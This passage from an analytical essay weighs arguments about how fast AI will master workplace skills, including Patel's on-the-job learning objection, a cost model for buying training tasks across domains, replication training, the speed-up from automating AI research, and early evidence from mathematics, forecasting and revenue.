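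Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will build a training pipeline for every such task in every workplace. Employers value human workers because those workers don't need a pipeline for each task.

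The example is more convincing than the inference from spending. A laboratory might pay to train its models on common software even if they learned well on the job, because one purchase serves every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals but answers that most jobs also need company-specific skills. That is probably true, but then the purchases are weak evidence, and models' performance in workplaces they have not seen is better evidence. Epoch AI's trials on its own work, where the best models met 65% of the requirements, support Patel's view. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on unfamiliar games supports his opponents' view, although a game is much shorter than a job.

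The comparison with immigrants also overlooks that employers, regulators and insurers have well-established ways of admitting a person to a job, such as licences and references, while many have none yet for a model. English hospitals took 5 to 13 months to approve the handling of patient data for one finished tool, and would have taken just as long for a more capable one. Patel's explanation is more plausible in an ordinary office, where staff can start using a chatbot the same day. The Carnegie Endowment combines the two explanations in a chart of the debate over AI and jobs, where its reasons for expecting a wait of more than ten years include both brittle models and friction inside organisations.

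### The price of a thousand domains

Laboratories might cover most office work by doing the tedious preparation, or "schlep", for one skill after another, a possibility that Patel's choice between learning on the job and distant AGI leaves out. On this view, which can be named after Wilson's *Schleppy AGI*, the labour is necessary but does not make progress slow.

A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Assume that economically important work consists of 1,000 domains, that each needs 5,000 practice tasks, and that a task costs $1,000 on average. Then

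1,000 domains × 5,000 tasks × $1,000 = $5 billion

Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so a leading laboratory could afford this within a year. Only the price has any support from market data. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 500 tasks per domain | $500 million |
| 50,000 tasks per domain | $50 billion |
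| $200 a task | $1 billion |
| $4,000 a task (ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400) | $20 billion |
| 20,000 domains | $100 billion |

The number of tasks needed per domain matters a great deal and is the hardest figure to estimate, because it depends on how reliable the model must be. In the experiments on speech recognition, halving the error took about ten times the data. If practice tasks followed the same rule, which nobody has established, halving the failures that remained after the first $5 billion would bring the total to $50 billion, and halving them again would bring it to $500 billion. In that case, a laboratory could afford to build a useful assistant for every domain long before it could afford to make them reliable enough that people need not check their work.

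The supply of experts is a different kind of limit. If each task takes ten hours to write and check, five million tasks take 50 million hours, or 25,000 people working full-time for a year. Mercor alone was paying 30,000 contractors in August 2026, though most cannot have been working full days. So the total is achievable, but experts are spread unevenly across domains. One domain needs 50,000 hours. Lawyers could easily supply that, but in a speciality with 200 practitioners worldwide, each would have to give 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Higher pay would attract some of them but would not produce new specialists in time.

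Poor quality would raise the cost further. If half the tasks were impossible or easy to cheat, the laboratory would have to buy twice as many and work out which ones to discard. The $5 billion also excludes testing and the computing needed to train on the tasks. At Mechanize's estimate of $480 a task, the computing would add $2.4 billion per training run. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to make. Even so, Epoch AI considers tests of this kind a flawed way to predict which jobs AI can do.

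Patel's macrophage example calls into question how the cost model defines a domain. If every workplace with its own way of preparing slides counts as one, there may be a million domains, and 5,000 tasks for each would cost $5 trillion. Even 50 tasks each would cost $50 billion. Extending models domain by domain therefore works only if purchased practice brings a model close enough to competence that written instructions and a few corrections are sufficient.

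### Whether varied practice produces general skill

Laboratories might not have to cover every domain. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually fine-tuned a language model separately for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict a similar change in reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that current training produces narrow skills that fail outside familiar settings, but they expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

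They measure the practice required by how long a person would take to do the tasks. By their account, DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Bringing reinforcement learning up to the scale of pretraining would take a thousand times as much computing. If the practice grew in proportion, it would total about 6,000 years, and they consider 10,000 years the right order of magnitude, which is comparable to the human effort behind the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

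The starting figure looks too high. DeepSeek reports using 26,000 mathematics problems for R1's reinforcement learning. At five minutes each, these would take about three months. Scaling up by a thousand would give roughly 250 years, plus the time for programming and other problems. Training on longer tasks could still raise the total to 10,000 years.

Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. The five million tasks in the thousand-domain model would provide that much practice if each took a person about 17.5 hours. So the schleppy route and the one Mechanize predicts could involve similar amounts of practice. They differ in whether the training also improves the AI at work that nobody bought tasks for.

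Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training" as an alternative to having people write all those tasks from scratch. A model receives a detailed specification and must reproduce an existing program, and the grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. Software written for other purposes can thus be used for training, although engineers still have to write thorough tests. AI can now reproduce programs on a large scale. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes using Claude to move a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

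That is impressive progress in the skill that replication training is meant to build, but it does not show that the skill transfers to nursing or tax law. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that replication training will lead to the full automation of labour, since a model that codes well may still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

Some evidence supports broader transfer. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models trained on mathematics and programming puzzles spontaneously develop strategies such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps, which should be useful in many fields. However, the stage of R1's training that focused on reasoning had mixed effects on its general helpfulness.

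### How much automated research can speed up

The most ambitious reply is that AI will take over AI research and find better ways to learn, after which the shortage of human labour will no longer matter. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that developers might soon build a system "smart enough to develop its own successor". A joint statement that Clark reprints, backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence among others, says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It adds that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

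Patel finds it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also asks why a laboratory that expected this would teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. The second objection is weak because slides bring in customers, who help pay for research. The first is stronger, but a system does not need to learn like a child to improve a learning algorithm. Anthropic's agents have beaten experienced researchers' ideas on problems that software could score quickly, though models have yet to show similar skill at choosing between untested proposals.

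The possible acceleration depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, identifies three things that determine it in any field: the share of research tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The earlier calculation for a laboratory that spends half its time on coding works for any share of the tasks, as long as their proportions stay fixed. If AI makes a share a of the work k times as fast, the whole speeds up by a factor of

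1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

| Share of work sped up (a) | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Automating 90% of the work therefore gives at most a tenfold speed-up, however fast the AI is. Once AI is a hundred times as fast as people, making it even faster adds little, whereas raising the automated share from 90% to 99% increases the pace more than fivefold. If AI caused all of the doubling in pace that METR estimates for Anthropic, it must have sped up at least half of the work.

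Gradualists can use this formula to argue that bottlenecks will hold progress back, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one. The limit also changes if people reorganise the work. Researchers might replace some slow experiments with simulations, which would shrink the part AI cannot speed up. Alternatively, faster research might produce more candidate drugs than hospitals can test, which would make that part larger.

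The same formula applies to porting. Suppose a hospital project takes six months of technical work and 18 months of contracts, approvals and installation. If AI did the technical work instantly, the project would still take 18 months, so it would be only a third faster. An office project with 11 weeks of technical work and one week of approvals would be 12 times as fast. Automated research would therefore widen the gap between domains with many outside constraints and those with few. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that when AI improves itself, a better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. Their argument is strong for hospitals, but much weaker for work that people do entirely on computers for customers who can accept it immediately.

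### Which domains came first

Each position implies something about the order in which AI should master domains. Few of the people who hold these positions list that order explicitly, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Early domains | Late domains |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: capability is mostly content | Those with the most recorded knowledge | Those with little written down |
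| Drexler: many separate services | Tasks with clear limits | Tasks that are hard to divide |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: slow adoption | Those where mistakes are cheap and few rules apply | Those that need new laws or institutions |
| Patel: models cannot learn on the job | Skills that many employers share | Work that depends on local knowledge, and robotics |
| Schleppy AGI: buy every skill | Large, well-paid fields | Small fields with few experts |
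| Barnett and colleagues: varied practice | Software, then many new tasks at once | Management and open-ended planning |
| Automated research | AI research, then most computer work | Work that needs slow physical trials |

Programming was among the first fields to advance rapidly. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, tests can check it, customers pay well for it, and AI laboratories need it themselves. Almost every row predicts this early success, so it is poor evidence for any one position. The same goes for the slow progress of robots, which lack recorded data, learn slowly from experience and have to work in the physical world.

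Mathematics is a more informative case. According to Karpathy, training on automatically checkable rewards became a major new stage of model development in 2025. By the autumn of 2026, AI had proved several famous conjectures. Mathematicians are few and the market for proofs is small, so a laboratory that bought the most commercially valuable skills first would have started with accounting or law. The order seems to have depended more on how easily a program could check the answer. Barnett and colleagues emphasise this factor most, since they want tasks that software can score automatically.

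Progress in office work has not followed the order that a strict domain-by-domain view predicts. The MIT survey of occupations found broad improvement, which fits poorly with Hanson's emphasis on specific tools. It fits better with the schleppy view, because laboratories were buying tasks in many professions at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because they thought good forecasters were already nearly as accurate as the available information allows. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the forecasting site Metaculus reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in the spring of 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in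 the site's open contest in September 2026, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The team results are so far consistent with the prediction. If it is right, the AI systems should now stop gaining on the professionals.

Patel's test of progress is commercial. He wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming more impressive at the pace the optimists predicted but more useful at the pace the sceptics predicted, and that the laboratories' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what AGI would earn. Anthropic's revenue has since grown from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). At that rate, the company would earn $68 billion a year, or about 0.2% of an assumed $30 trillion in pay for the world's office workers,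 which is still between two and three orders of magnitude short. Patel expected the models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all office work, and that revenue may well arrive early. He also thought that learning on the job at a human level might take another five to ten years, and one year of results is too little to judge that.
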